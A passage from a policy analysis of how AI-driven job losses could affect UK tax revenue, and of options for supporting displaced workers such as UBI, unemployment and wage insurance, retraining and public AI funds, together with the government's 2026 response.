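When a British company replaces an employee with AI, some of the money it used to pay her goes to the companies that supply the AI. These might be three American companies, with one providing the model, Nvidia supplying the chips it runs on, and the third owning the data centre. If the data centre is in Britain, its staff and local suppliers earn something and the owner pays business rates. Most of the profit goes to the companies that own the model and the chips.

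Britain can tax the profits that foreign companies make in the country, but multinational groups have some freedom over where they record those profits. Some of the profit also comes back to British savers, who own shares in American technology companies through their pensions. But those savers may not be the people who lost their jobs.

Powell thinks Britain is especially vulnerable because financial and professional services, which bring in the most tax, are among the industries most exposed to AI, while the companies likely to profit are largely outside the British tax base. In *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, Alexander (2026) mapped the country's data centres and found that American technology giants were taking over the sector, even though much of the existing capacity was unused.

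Turning investors away would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Powell recommends attracting AI companies to Britain so that they pay tax there, or finding new ways to tax their profits. A company that develops and sells its products from London would probably pay much more tax than one that only rents a data centre in Northumberland.

### Darren Jones's warning about tax

After leaving Starmer's cabinet, the Labour MP Darren Jones raised the same problem. International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reported his warning in September that AI could reduce tax receipts and increase demand for welfare if it removed jobs faster than new ones appeared.

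He developed the argument on 30 November in the Mackintosh lecture, an annual political lecture in Haddington, Scotland. Jones (2026), in *A modern Britain*, says Labour has relied for almost 70 years on growing the economy, taxing the proceeds and spending them on public services. That works if growth reaches workers, who pay tax on their wages and again when they spend them. Jones feared that AI would leave fewer people in work and that other countries would tax wealth generated in Britain.

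He cited estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers. The cost could reach £50bn in lost tax from workers and £20bn in extra welfare spending, together more than the 2025/26 defence budget. Policy in Practice describes the trust as a new "policy accelerator" that studies extreme scenarios for 2030, so these figures are estimates of how bad things could get rather than a central forecast.

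To see how the tax loss would arise, suppose a finance administrator earns £39,000, about the median for a full-time employee in 2025. At current rates she pays £5,286 in income tax and £2,114 in National Insurance, and her employer pays another £5,100 in National Insurance. The government receives £12,500 a year in total, and the employer spends £44,100 before pension contributions.

If the employer replaces her with software from a foreign company that pays no British tax on the sale, the employer keeps whatever it saves as profit and pays 25% corporation tax on it.

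| Annual software bill | Employer's extra profit | Extra corporation tax | Net tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £44,100 | £0 | £0 | £12,500 |
| £10,000 | £34,100 | £8,525 | £3,975 |
| £0 | £44,100 | £11,025 | £1,475 |

Even if the software were free, the extra corporation tax would not quite replace the tax on her salary. The government would also have to pay any benefits she claimed. But if she found another job at the same salary, the government would get back the £12,500 and keep the extra corporation tax. The effect on the public finances therefore depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay.

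Losing better-paid jobs would reduce tax revenue more. At £60,000, income tax and employee and employer National Insurance come to about £22,900, so a salary roughly 50% higher brings in over 80% more tax. Jones said some businesses were already considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with younger, cheaper staff who were better at using AI. That would reduce tax revenue even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

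### How higher productivity could replace the revenue

So far, there is little evidence from the companies most exposed to AI of a collapse in tax revenue. The TUC notes that Klein Teeselink found a 4.5% fall in employment at highly exposed British firms, but also a rise of more than £1,300 in average pay. If a firm with 100 employees on £39,000 experienced both changes, its wage bill would fall by only about 1.3%. The income tax and National Insurance on those wages would barely change, because the extra pay is all above the tax-free allowances. Part of the rise in average pay probably came from hiring fewer juniors, so the remaining staff may not have had much of a pay rise.

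Tax revenue can recover in other ways too. If AI makes a company's services cheaper, its customers have more to spend elsewhere, which supports other jobs and brings in value added tax. Companies that become more productive may expand and hire. If AI also makes public services cheaper to run, the government needs less revenue to provide them.

The size of these gains is very uncertain, and the government's own figure is much lower than the one it used to promote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the plan's £400bn estimate came from a 2023 report, which Google had commissioned. The government more recently estimated that AI could add between £55bn and £140bn to the economy in 2030, with a central estimate of £120bn. Narayan called the estimates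 "hugely uncertain".

British taxes take a little over a third of national income, so an extra £120bn might bring in roughly £43bn a year. That would cover most of the £50bn in Jones's worst case, but not the further £20bn in welfare spending. The comparison is rough because the two estimates make different assumptions about AI, and because the extra income may not be taxed at the average rate. If most of it goes to profits instead of wages, the government will probably collect less. According to the TUC, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, noted in March 2026 that advanced technology could reduce workers' share of income and shrink the tax base.

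Kendall (2026), in *Prepare or decline*, argued in November that the benefits of AI adoption and other technology investment were already visible in Britain's stronger-than-expected growth. She may be right, but it is as hard to show that AI caused the growth as to show that it caused weak hiring. The timing is also awkward for any chancellor counting on that growth, because tax on a salary stops when the job ends, while a new business may take years to make a taxable profit.

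## Universal basic income and its alternatives for displaced workers

Stockwood's "some sort of" universal basic income (UBI) would reach everyone who lost a job to AI, including people the current benefits system misses. But most of the money would go to people who still had jobs. With a much smaller budget, the government could pay displaced workers more through unemployment insurance, or top up their wages when they took lower-paid work, though either scheme would miss some of them.

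### The case for paying everyone

Neither a UBI nor ordinary unemployment benefits depend on why a job disappeared. The difficulty of establishing the cause is therefore a good reason to avoid a special benefit for people displaced by AI, but a weak one for choosing a UBI. Economists with millions of job adverts still can't say how much of Britain's hiring slump AI has caused. A benefits officer would find it even harder to decide why an insurer had dismissed one claims handler if, in the same year, the company had bought AI software, lost a large customer and faced a higher National Insurance bill. A payment reserved for people displaced by AI would produce thousands of disputes like that.

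The gaps in the existing system are a better reason. New claimants of universal credit, the main means-tested benefit, usually wait five weeks for their first payment. They may get nothing if their partner earns too much or they have over £16,000 in savings. The claims handler could instead apply for new style jobseeker's allowance, which does not depend on her partner's income. But it lasts only about six months and requires enough National Insurance contributions from the previous two tax years, which a graduate looking for a first job does not have.

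The self-employed can't claim that allowance either, and AI is already taking work from some of them. The TUC cites a survey of creative workers in which 32% of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI. A UBI would cover both illustrators and graduates without any change to the rules.

Supporters also expect AI to concentrate wealth. In *From innovation to inequality*, White (2025), a lecturer at King's College London, points out that the largest technology companies employ few people relative to their revenue, so a small group takes much of the profit. But White says any such policy would also have to deal with who owns these companies and how they make their money. In *Universal basic income as a new social contract*, Almeida and Ponce Bertello (2025) think a UBI would need sustainable funding and investment in education to succeed.

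### What a UBI would cost

Paying everyone of working age in Britain the basic rate of universal credit would cost £206bn a year. In 2025–26 that rate was £92.05 a week, or about £400 a month, for a single person aged 25 or over, and Britain has about 43 million people aged 16 to 64 (43 million × £92.05 × 52). The total matches the IFS's estimate in *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025), which notes that it is more than the NHS budget.

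The government would get some of this back. It could stop paying the basic part of universal credit to about 8 million claimants. This would save at most £38bn, because many already receive a reduced amount. It could also abolish the personal allowance, the first £12,570 of income on which people pay no income tax. About 30 million working-age taxpayers would then pay £2,514 more each.

| | £bn a year |
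|---|---|
| Gross cost of the UBI | 206 |
| Universal credit it would replace | −38 |
| Extra tax from abolishing the personal allowance | −75 |
| Still to find | 93 |

Based on these rough deductions, the basic rate of income tax would have to rise from 20% to about 29%, since each extra penny would raise about £11bn with the allowance gone. A claims handler on £30,000 would receive £4,787 in UBI and pay about £5,200 more in tax, leaving her roughly £430 a year worse off. Someone on £25,000 would about break even.

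If the claims handler lost her job and qualified for universal credit, the UBI would leave her no better off than under the current system, because it would replace her basic benefit pound for pound. She would gain if her partner's earnings or the couple's savings ruled her out of universal credit. The UBI would therefore help some displaced workers, but £92 a week would not go far towards a mortgage.

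Published estimates of the net cost can be much lower. In *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, Widerquist and Arndt (2023) modelled a more generous UBI of £8,040 a year for adults and £4,020 for children. They estimated the net cost at about £45bn, or 2% of national income, although paying £8,040 to 53 million adults would cost more than £400bn.

Widerquist and Arndt reach £45bn by counting only the money that moves from one family to another. People who gain from their scheme pay 50% tax on their earnings, so a single adult earning £16,080 would hand back the whole £8,040. The £45bn is the net gain to the 54% of families who come out ahead. The £93bn in the table, by contrast, includes tax that people would pay towards their own UBI. Both methods are legitimate, but a chancellor would still have to get the higher tax rates through Parliament. The £45bn estimate also uses 2019/20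 figures, and prices have risen by more than a quarter since then.

A smaller payment would be easier to afford. Sceptical Scot's *Basic income is feasible and affordable* (2019) describes a plan from the campaign group Compass to pay £60 a week to adults under 65, £40 to children and £175 to older people, at a net cost of £28bn. The plan would have abolished child benefit and the state pension but kept most other benefits, including the means-tested ones, and with them most of the complexity that a UBI is supposed to remove. Displaced workers also could not live on £60 a week.

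A time-limited payment to displaced workers would cost far less than a UBI. The government plans a new unemployment benefit worth £7,330 a year, according to the IFS, which is about 50% more than the UBI in the table. Paying it for a full year would cost £733m for 100,000 displaced workers and £7.3bn for a million. If the government chose the UBI and a million people lost their jobs, only about £1 in every £43 spent would go to them.

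The difference would narrow if AI put a large part of the workforce out of work. Supporting seven million people, the upper estimate that Darren Jones cited, would cost £51bn a year under the targeted scheme. A UBI would also be harder to fund then, because it would rely on income tax from people in work.

### Would people work less?

Critics of a UBI also worry that people would work less. Universal credit requires most unemployed claimants to look for a job, and a UBI would not. People on universal credit also lose 55p of it for each extra pound they earn above a threshold. A UBI would remove that penalty, but the IFS argues that the taxes needed to fund a UBI would undo the improvement. Several trials have tested how people respond.

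Finland ran the most relevant basic income trial. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, tax-free, in place of the minimum unemployment benefit. Officials picked the participants at random and did not let them refuse, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. Participants no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. Normally, someone who took a job at €2,000 a month would lose 66% of the wage to tax and reduced benefits. In the trial the loss fell to 43%, according to *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021).

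In the first year, the recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gain rose to 6.6 days in the second year. But Finland tightened its unemployment benefit rules in January 2018, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the second-year gain came from the basic income.

Participants in Finland's basic income trial didn't stop working when the state stopped requiring them to look for jobs, but better incentives did little to get them into work either. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, a summary from the research institute that evaluated the trial, says the trial's incentives were larger than any realistic national policy could offer. Finland left income tax unchanged for the trial, whereas a country paying everyone a basic income would have to raise it.

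The trial also left out the people most like Stockwood's displaced workers. Finns who have recently lost a steady job and belong to an unemployment fund receive a benefit based on their old wages. This benefit averaged €1,371 a month in 2017. The researchers instead drew their sample from people on the flat-rate minimum benefit, many of whom had been out of work for a long time. A third had only a basic education.

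*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that cash did reduce work. The study followed 3,000 people on low incomes in two American states, all aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Two non-profit organisations gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave $50 a month to the other 2,000 for comparison. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

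The share of recipients in the labour force fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The first version of the research estimated the fall in participation at 2.0 points, but a revision in September 2025 nearly doubled that estimate. Recipients' own earnings fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents for every dollar they received.

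Vivalt and colleagues found little evidence that recipients used the security to find a better job, retrain or start a business, as supporters of a UBI hope they will. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to do it, and their jobs were no better. Younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They also reported feeling better in the first year, but this improvement disappeared by the second.

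Studies of other American pilots found less effect on work. Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (2024) concluded that, on average, they did not appreciably discourage it. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. These averages can hide differences between small and large trials. The study by Vivalt and colleagues deserves more weight than most because it was large, lasted three years and kept in touch with 96% of participants to the end.

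The Welsh government's trial was the most generous but has produced no measured results yet. It offered £1,600 a month before tax (£1,280 after) for two years to people leaving care who turned 18 between July 2022 and June 2023. Almost everyone eligible took part, 644 people in all. The Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (2026) reports interviews in which some recipients said the money had let them study or wait for a suitable job. Others said they had felt less urgency to find one, and one head of service described young people who gave up work because they no longer needed the pay.

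When the payments stopped, some of the care leavers went straight onto universal credit, and several ran through their savings or fell into debt. A temporary payment to displaced workers could end just as abruptly, so it might be better to reduce it in stages. The evaluators expect to publish figures on employment, health and finances in 2027. The Welsh government has already decided against continuing the scheme because of its cost, according to Basic Income Today's *Hundreds of care leavers were given free money, no strings attached*.

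The Policy Institute's *Cash transfers for care leavers* (2026) found that, in a smaller British trial, care leavers who received a single payment of £2,000 were more likely to have stable housing than those who did not. This suggests that a lump sum can help someone through a difficult period, but it doesn't show how a regular income would affect employment.

None of these trials can predict the effects of a permanent UBI during mass job losses. People who know the money will stop in two or three years have good reason to stay in work, so a permanent payment might reduce employment more. Trials also reach too few people to change wages, rents or taxes. If everyone received a UBI, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs, and landlords might raise rents.

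The effect of a UBI on output also depends on the state of the labour market. Most of the American recipients who worked less could have found jobs, so the economy lost some output. If AI had left ten applicants for every vacancy, a person who stopped looking would leave the job to one of the other nine. A weaker incentive to work would then reduce output less than the trials suggest, although the government would still have to pay for the UBI from a smaller tax base.

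### Insurance against losing a wage

Each alternative below is applied to a hypothetical 100,000 people who lose jobs paying £30,000 a year and use the scheme in full. The £25,000 new salary in the wage insurance example and the £5,000 course fee are illustrative.

| Scheme | Who could claim | What each person would get | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate unemployment insurance | People out of work with enough National Insurance contributions | £140.55 a week for a year | £730m |
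| Earnings-linked insurance | Employees with 12 months in work | 65% of their old pay for three months | £490m, less with a cap |
| Wage insurance | People who take a job at £25,000 | Half of the lost pay for a year | £250m |
| Paid retraining | People with a place on a course | £140.55 a week for a year and a £5,000 course | £1.2bn |

Britain gives unusually little financial support to people who have just lost a job. According to the IFS (2025), a single homeowner on the average wage keeps 12% of her disposable income after losing her job, compared with an average of 55% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Most western European countries replace about 60% to 80% of a worker's previous earnings, up to a cap. Britain had no such system when the pandemic began, so it had to design the furlough scheme from scratch. The IFS mentions AI among the future shocks that could justify higher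 temporary benefits.

The first scheme in the table is the government's plan, proposed in March 2025, to replace jobseeker's allowance and the equivalent benefit for people too ill to work with a single payment of £140.55 a week. It would include the self-employed. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Welfare reform bulletin October 2025* (2025) gave 2028/29 as the date for the change. UK Parliament's *Employment and Support Allowance* (2026) records that by 23 November 2026 the details were still undecided and ministers had not assessed the effect on claimants.

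The payment would be over 50% higher than jobseeker's allowance but less than a third of what the claims handler used to take home. Many displaced workers wouldn't get it. The IFS estimated that 730,000 people had been out of work for six months or less, and that 440,000 of them had paid enough National Insurance to claim. Only about 90,000 were receiving a contributory benefit. People on universal credit have little reason to apply, because their universal credit falls by a pound for every pound of contributory benefit they receive. Unless ministers change that rule, many of the poorest displaced workers would gain nothing from the higher rate.

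The reform would probably save money, because people with long-term illnesses would lose a benefit that most of them can now claim indefinitely. The IFS put the eventual saving at £1.4bn a year if the new payment lasted six months and £0.6bn if it lasted twelve. Some people who lost the benefit could claim more universal credit instead, but 41% of current claimants receive no means-tested benefit that would make up the difference. The Resolution Foundation's *The good, the bad and the messy* describes the plan as more generous to people who lose their jobs and less generous to those who are ill.

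The second scheme in the table follows a proposal in the Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard*. The proposal would have covered every employee who had worked for the previous 12 months, whatever their National Insurance record. The think tank estimated that it would cost £0.4bn a year, with 50,000 people eligible. The claims handler would be much better off under this scheme than on a flat rate, at least for three months.

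Earnings insurance would cost much more in a slump. An earlier Resolution Foundation scheme would have paid 80% of previous earnings, up to £2,500 a month. Law360's *Replace Universal Credit With Earnings Insurance, Study Says* reports that three months of cover would have cost £0.9bn a year in a normal labour market but £3.3bn with unemployment at its 2009 level. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the cost of a UBI.

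Unemployment insurance also leads people to take longer to find work. Across the studies the IFS reviewed, each extra month of benefit typically delayed their return by just under a week, and most of the research found that the extra time did not lead to better jobs. This delay is small compared with the benefit of a year's security. A greater weakness is that insurance is designed for people who will soon find another job. Only 53% of British spells out of work end within a year, and an office clerk whose whole occupation is shrinking may need longer.

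Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that some American workers who lose their jobs to AI won't have earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, and that many who do qualify never claim it.

### Topping up lower wages and paying for training

Unemployment insurance stops when someone finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance then makes up part of the difference, usually for a limited time. If the claims handler's salary fell from £30,000 to £25,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay her £2,500 a year.

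The United States offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to $10,000 over two years. It was part of the assistance programme that Jamie Dimon said "did not work". But the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

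Wage insurance is cheap partly because it pays nothing to people who can't find work. It would not help the graduate either, because she has no previous wage to insure. Some of the money would go to people who would have taken the lower-paid job anyway, and some employers might offer less because they knew the state would make up part of the difference. Wage insurance would suit a gradual change, in which displaced workers could find jobs but not equally good ones.

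Retraining, by contrast, could restore a displaced worker's earnings, but it takes time, and she needs an income while she studies. The short courses in AI skills that ministers have promised may help a claims handler use AI in her present job, but becoming an electrician takes years. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people and found that the average effect on employment was close to zero at first and grew after two or three years. Officials also have to guess which occupations will still be hiring by then, which is harder when AI is improving quickly.

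In Finland's experiment, people receiving a basic income no longer had to use employment services, but they continued to take part at a high rate. Verho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra money participants received, which included €9 a day for expenses. That suggests the British government could fill a useful course by paying people to attend, without making it compulsory or threatening to cut their benefits.

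The TUC would act while people are still employed. Its five-point plan would give unions a legal right to bargain over the introduction of AI and reserve a third of board seats for elected workers at companies with more than 250 employees. The TUC also wants employers to spend more on training and the government to revive the Union Learning Fund, which supported courses organised through unions. Stronger benefits for people between jobs come last on its list, as something for "the longer term".

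Bargaining could prevent some redundancies. A union might persuade an insurer to shrink its claims department by leaving vacancies empty, or to retrain the clerks before installing the software. But only about one in eight private-sector employees belongs to a union, and people applying for their first job have nobody to negotiate for them. An agreement to protect existing staff may leave fewer openings for them. The TUC did not publish a cost for the package. Employers would bear most of the cost of bargaining and training, while the government would have to fund the better benefits.

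### Who would pay

The insurance schemes are cheap enough to fund from ordinary taxation, at least while job losses remain limited. A UBI would cost too much for that, so its supporters look to the companies that profit from AI for funding. If Stockwood's windfall levy on technology companies raised £1bn a year, it could pay every working-age adult £23 a year, or pay 136,000 displaced workers the planned unemployment insurance for a full year.

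Raising even £1bn could be difficult because the profits may not be reported in Britain. Suppose British employers pay £10m for AI software to the London subsidiary of an American company. The subsidiary spends £500,000 on staff and pays £9m to a foreign company in the same group for the right to sell the software. It reports a £500,000 profit in Britain and pays £125,000 in corporation tax. If the employers buy directly from abroad, the supplier may owe no British corporation tax.

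Tax rules require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But no unrelated company sells the same AI model, so the tax authority has no obvious price for comparison. Britain introduced a windfall tax in 2022 on companies extracting oil and gas from British waters. Those companies couldn't move the oilfields, whereas a technology company can hold the rights to its software almost anywhere.

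Taxing sales would avoid some of this. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The same rate on AI software would collect £200,000 from the £10m of sales, wherever the supplier recorded its profit. Suppliers might raise their prices, and British employers would then bear much of the cost. Donald Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies this way.

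Powell thinks the right tax depends on who receives the gains from AI. If a few AI developers take most of the profit, the government should tax them specifically. If the gains spread to all the companies that use AI, it should raise corporation tax, because profits would make up more of the economy and wages less. Powell recommends preparing for both, and says that Britain will need agreements with other countries to tax the developers. Some of the companies that would pay have proposed similar measures. OpenAI, for example, published a plan in 2026 that promoted taxes on robots and a national wealth fund.

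Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, prefers ownership to a new tax. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public assets help private companies make money. It would grow out of the government's existing AI investment fund. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026), published in September, lists what the public would contribute, including research money, government contracts, data, planning permission and scarce grid connections.

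Byrne was responding partly to a May 2026 poll by King's College London. It found that 65% of the public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought everyone would share them fairly. People who feel that way may well support a public fund, but the published results don't show whether they would support a UBI.

Owning shares gets around part of the tax problem. A shareholder in an American parent company benefits from its profits wherever it records them, whereas a stake in its British data centre would bring in only a share of that centre's profits. The government could use connections to the electricity grid to bargain for shares. Byrne reports that 315 data-centre projects have applied for connections, and that companies such as Microsoft have been offered dates as late as 2033. But a developer that can get cheaper power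 sooner in another country doesn't have to agree.

The Labour MP Anna Gelderd, writing for LabourList (2026), proposed a different source of government income, a fund that would license public datasets to companies in return for royalties, a share of revenue or, in some cases, equity. Ministers were also considering requiring data centres to invest in nearby communities, according to *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026).

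A public fund could eventually help pay for a UBI, but it would need about £1.1tn to give each of the 43 million working-age adults £1,000 a year from a 4% return. The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500m, which at the same rate would produce less than 50p a year per adult. Alaska pays all its residents a dividend, usually around $1,500 a year, from a fund built on oil revenue, but it has fewer than a million people and began saving in the 1970s.

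The government would also have to choose its investments well. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, found that Americans already owned more than a third of the companies that the government's flagship AI fund had backed. American ownership need not reduce the fund's return, and buying shares in successful American companies might be the best way to increase it. In that case, a fund meant to make money for the public would sometimes have to turn down British start-ups that ministers wanted to support.

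## What British policy did for displaced workers in 2026

Blackhurst complained in January 2026 that ministers had no policy for the downside of AI. That year Starmer's government, and then Andy Burnham's, paid for research on AI and jobs, offered every adult free training and expanded work placements for young people. But neither prime minister announced a payment for people who lost their jobs to AI, and most of the new help suited people who still had a job or were under 25.

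### The AI and the Future of Work Unit

Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that Diana Johnson, the employment minister, told Parliament in late 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs benefits, had made no current assessment of how AI might affect employment. Johnson, speaking a few months before Stockwood's interview, added that the government was planning for a range of outcomes and watching the data. A Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, "none of it for external consumption". Ministers may therefore have known more than they admitted, but colleges couldn't use unpublished research to decide which courses to run.

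Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute had already estimated how many people might need help. In its most likely scenario, according to Vickers, nearly 1.5 million workers eventually lose their jobs to AI, and redundancies peak at close to 100,000 extra a year around 2040. In its worst scenario, three million people lose their jobs, and the peak is 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s. Paying all 274,000 the planned unemployment insurance for a full year, at £7,330 each, would cost about £2bn. But Carsten Jung of the IPPR told Vickers that AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, had probably brought the disruption forward.

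Kendall announced the AI and the Future of Work Unit on 28 January. According to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, the unit would monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market and advise on when ministers should introduce new policies. Its expert panel included the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Naomi Weir of the CBI, Prospect trade union leader Mike Clancy, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). The institute's Pissarides Review of work and wellbeing had recommended a cross-government unit a year earlier, in January 2025, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026).

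Clancy called for a coordinated workforce plan as well as advice, because employers that cut junior and graduate jobs now could run short of experienced staff later (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). For example, an accountancy firm that takes on no trainees for three years will eventually have a three-year gap in the people it can promote to manager.

Advice on when to act is of little use without a planned policy. The January announcement didn't name a policy that ministers would introduce if job losses mounted, or specify how large the losses would have to be first.

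### What a 20-minute course can do

The government's main offer to workers was the AI Skills Boost, a set of free online courses open to any adult. The shortest took less than 20 minutes. The courses taught people to use AI to draft text, create content and do administrative work, and everyone who completed one received a virtual badge. The government's partners included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, as well as the NHS and several employers' groups. The technology companies were a reasonable choice to give a short introduction to their own products, but they have more reason to train new users of AI than to help a clerk find work in an occupation that AI is less likely to affect.

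A course like this could help an insurance claims handler whose employer has just bought an AI tool, but it would help much less if the insurer then needed fewer handlers. Suppose the insurer employs 100 handlers and the tool lets each one deal with 25% more claims. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only 80 handlers. Training might make one handler more likely to keep her job, but if all 100 take the same course, none of them gains an advantage and the insurer still cuts 20 jobs.

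Ministers could reasonably reply that a company whose staff use AI well may win customers from one whose staff don't. Government research published that day found that only 21% of British workers felt confident using AI at work, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Training could therefore save some jobs, but mostly by moving the losses to less capable competitors.

Euan Blair, whose company Multiverse sells workplace training, called AI skills "the best possible insurance policy" against automation. Unlike most insurance, the AI Skills Boost would not pay the claims handler when she lost her job and would only give her access to more courses.

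To change occupation, she would need much longer training and money to live on during it. Jung told Vickers that people who leave a job to retrain lose all their income and, if they have no savings, go straight onto benefits. The January package included £27m over four years for TechLocal, a scheme to fund AI degrees and traineeships and help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs. The package also offered to pay the tuition and living costs of up to 100 master's students. These measures were small and suited people starting a career in technology. Even the modest survey estimate of about 42,000 British jobs lost to AI over three years is 42 times TechLocal's jobs target.

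### How many people took the training

The government promised to train 10 million workers, but it measured progress by counting courses. *AI Skills Boost* (2026) reports that people completed 1,001,147 courses between June 2025 and January 2026, a total that counts someone who finished three courses three times. It includes courses taken by the partner companies' own employees and courses from One Big Thing, a government training initiative, and it combines basic introductions with advanced training in subjects such as machine learning engineering. The government cited commercial confidentiality when it declined to give separate figures for each company or course, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the courses were 20-minute introductions or how many of the learners were in jobs at risk.

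The companies would probably have done some of this training anyway. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK, said in January that the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people there in AI. That is 50% more than the number of courses all 11 partners had reported to the programme.

Far fewer people had signed up to the government's own training website, the AI Skills Hub. PwC UK, the accountancy firm that designed the site with a government agency, counted just over 2,000 registered users in the site's first seven months. The number had grown to 65,965 by 24 April 2026, according to a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those users would have had to complete about 15 courses each to reach a million courses, so most of the training presumably took place on the companies' own websites and among their own staff. The answer did not give the number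 of people who had taken courses, which the MP had asked for.

In his London Tech Week speech on 8 June, Starmer said that 1.7 million workers had received AI training. The UK government's press release from the same day, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, says instead that people had completed 1.7 million courses. The press release is more likely to be right, since the January total also counted courses. At the pace of those months, the programme would reach roughly 10 million completed courses by the end of 2030. If the average trainee took two courses, it would have reached 5 million people, half the target.

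Officials estimated that training 10 million workers could add over £7.5bn a year to the economy. They assumed that each trained worker would produce 1% more, and called the estimate "highly uncertain". They cited International Monetary Fund research which found that people with AI skills earn about 8% more than others in the same occupation. But those people may have been more able or ambitious to begin with, and many will have learned far more than a short course can teach.

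The government said it would measure the economic returns more accurately as the programme went on. It does not seem to have published any evaluation of whether trainees kept their jobs, found new ones or earned more. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), published by the Learning and Work Institute in September, concludes that the British workforce did not yet have the skills to adopt AI successfully on a large scale.

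### London Tech Week and the AI Economics Institute

Starmer opened the June speech with a story about displaced workers, although he didn't use that term. People in Warrington, in north-west England, had made soap for more than 130 years at a factory that Unilever later closed. A developer was turning the site into an AI data centre, which Starmer said would bring "new skilled jobs". He did not say how many people had worked at the factory or how many the data centre would employ. Data centres usually need few permanent staff, so it may employ fewer people than the factory did.

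He then listed what the government was doing for working people as technology advanced: more apprenticeships, reform of higher education, higher standards in technical learning and the Youth Guarantee, which offers young people work or training. "They are our answer to a changing economy," he said. These measures mainly help people starting their working lives. He also announced an AI tool that helps unemployed people look for jobs and write CVs, which a claims handler who loses her job at 45 could use. Lord Knight, a former Labour employment minister, had told Vickers he was worried about middle-aged workers who lose their jobs to technology and then "lose hope" of retraining.

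The government also announced more than £200m to help companies adopt AI, with the largest part, £100m, going to match British businesses with British AI suppliers. £200m could have paid the planned unemployment insurance to about 27,000 people for a year. Successful adoption could raise the tax revenue that pays for benefits, so the two kinds of spending aren't really alternatives. But adoption also makes some job losses happen sooner, and ministers set aside no money for the people who would lose those jobs.

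That day the government launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute took over the AI and the Future of Work Unit, including its work programme and access to LinkedIn data. The unit had existed separately for just over four months. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, became the institute's chair.

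The institute could make it much easier to tell whether AI is eliminating British jobs. It planned to explore with the tax authority and the ONS what data researchers could use, and to link public records with private ones. If it managed to add LinkedIn job titles to tax records, which lack them, it could follow junior analysts or claims handlers from one employer to another. The institute's research prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists priorities that include how AI affects wages, how workers move between jobs and how the gains are split between workers and owners.

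Thirty-three organisations, including BT, HSBC and Rolls-Royce, also volunteered to share information about how they were using AI. Several of them, such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, sell AI. Companies that have handled the change badly are less likely to offer their records, so the institute will need official data to check whether the volunteers are typical.

By June 2026 the government had a much better plan for detecting job losses than for responding to them. It described the institute as "not a policy-setting body", so departments would still have to decide what to do with its findings. The prospectus describes planned dashboards and scenarios but sets no threshold at which ministers should act, and its priority questions don't cover which benefits would best support displaced workers.

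### What ministers told the Business and Trade Committee

On 8 July three ministers gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce. They were Kate Dearden (employment rights), Blair McDougall (small business) and Narayan (AI). Burnham was about to replace Starmer, so the ministers knew they might soon be out of office.

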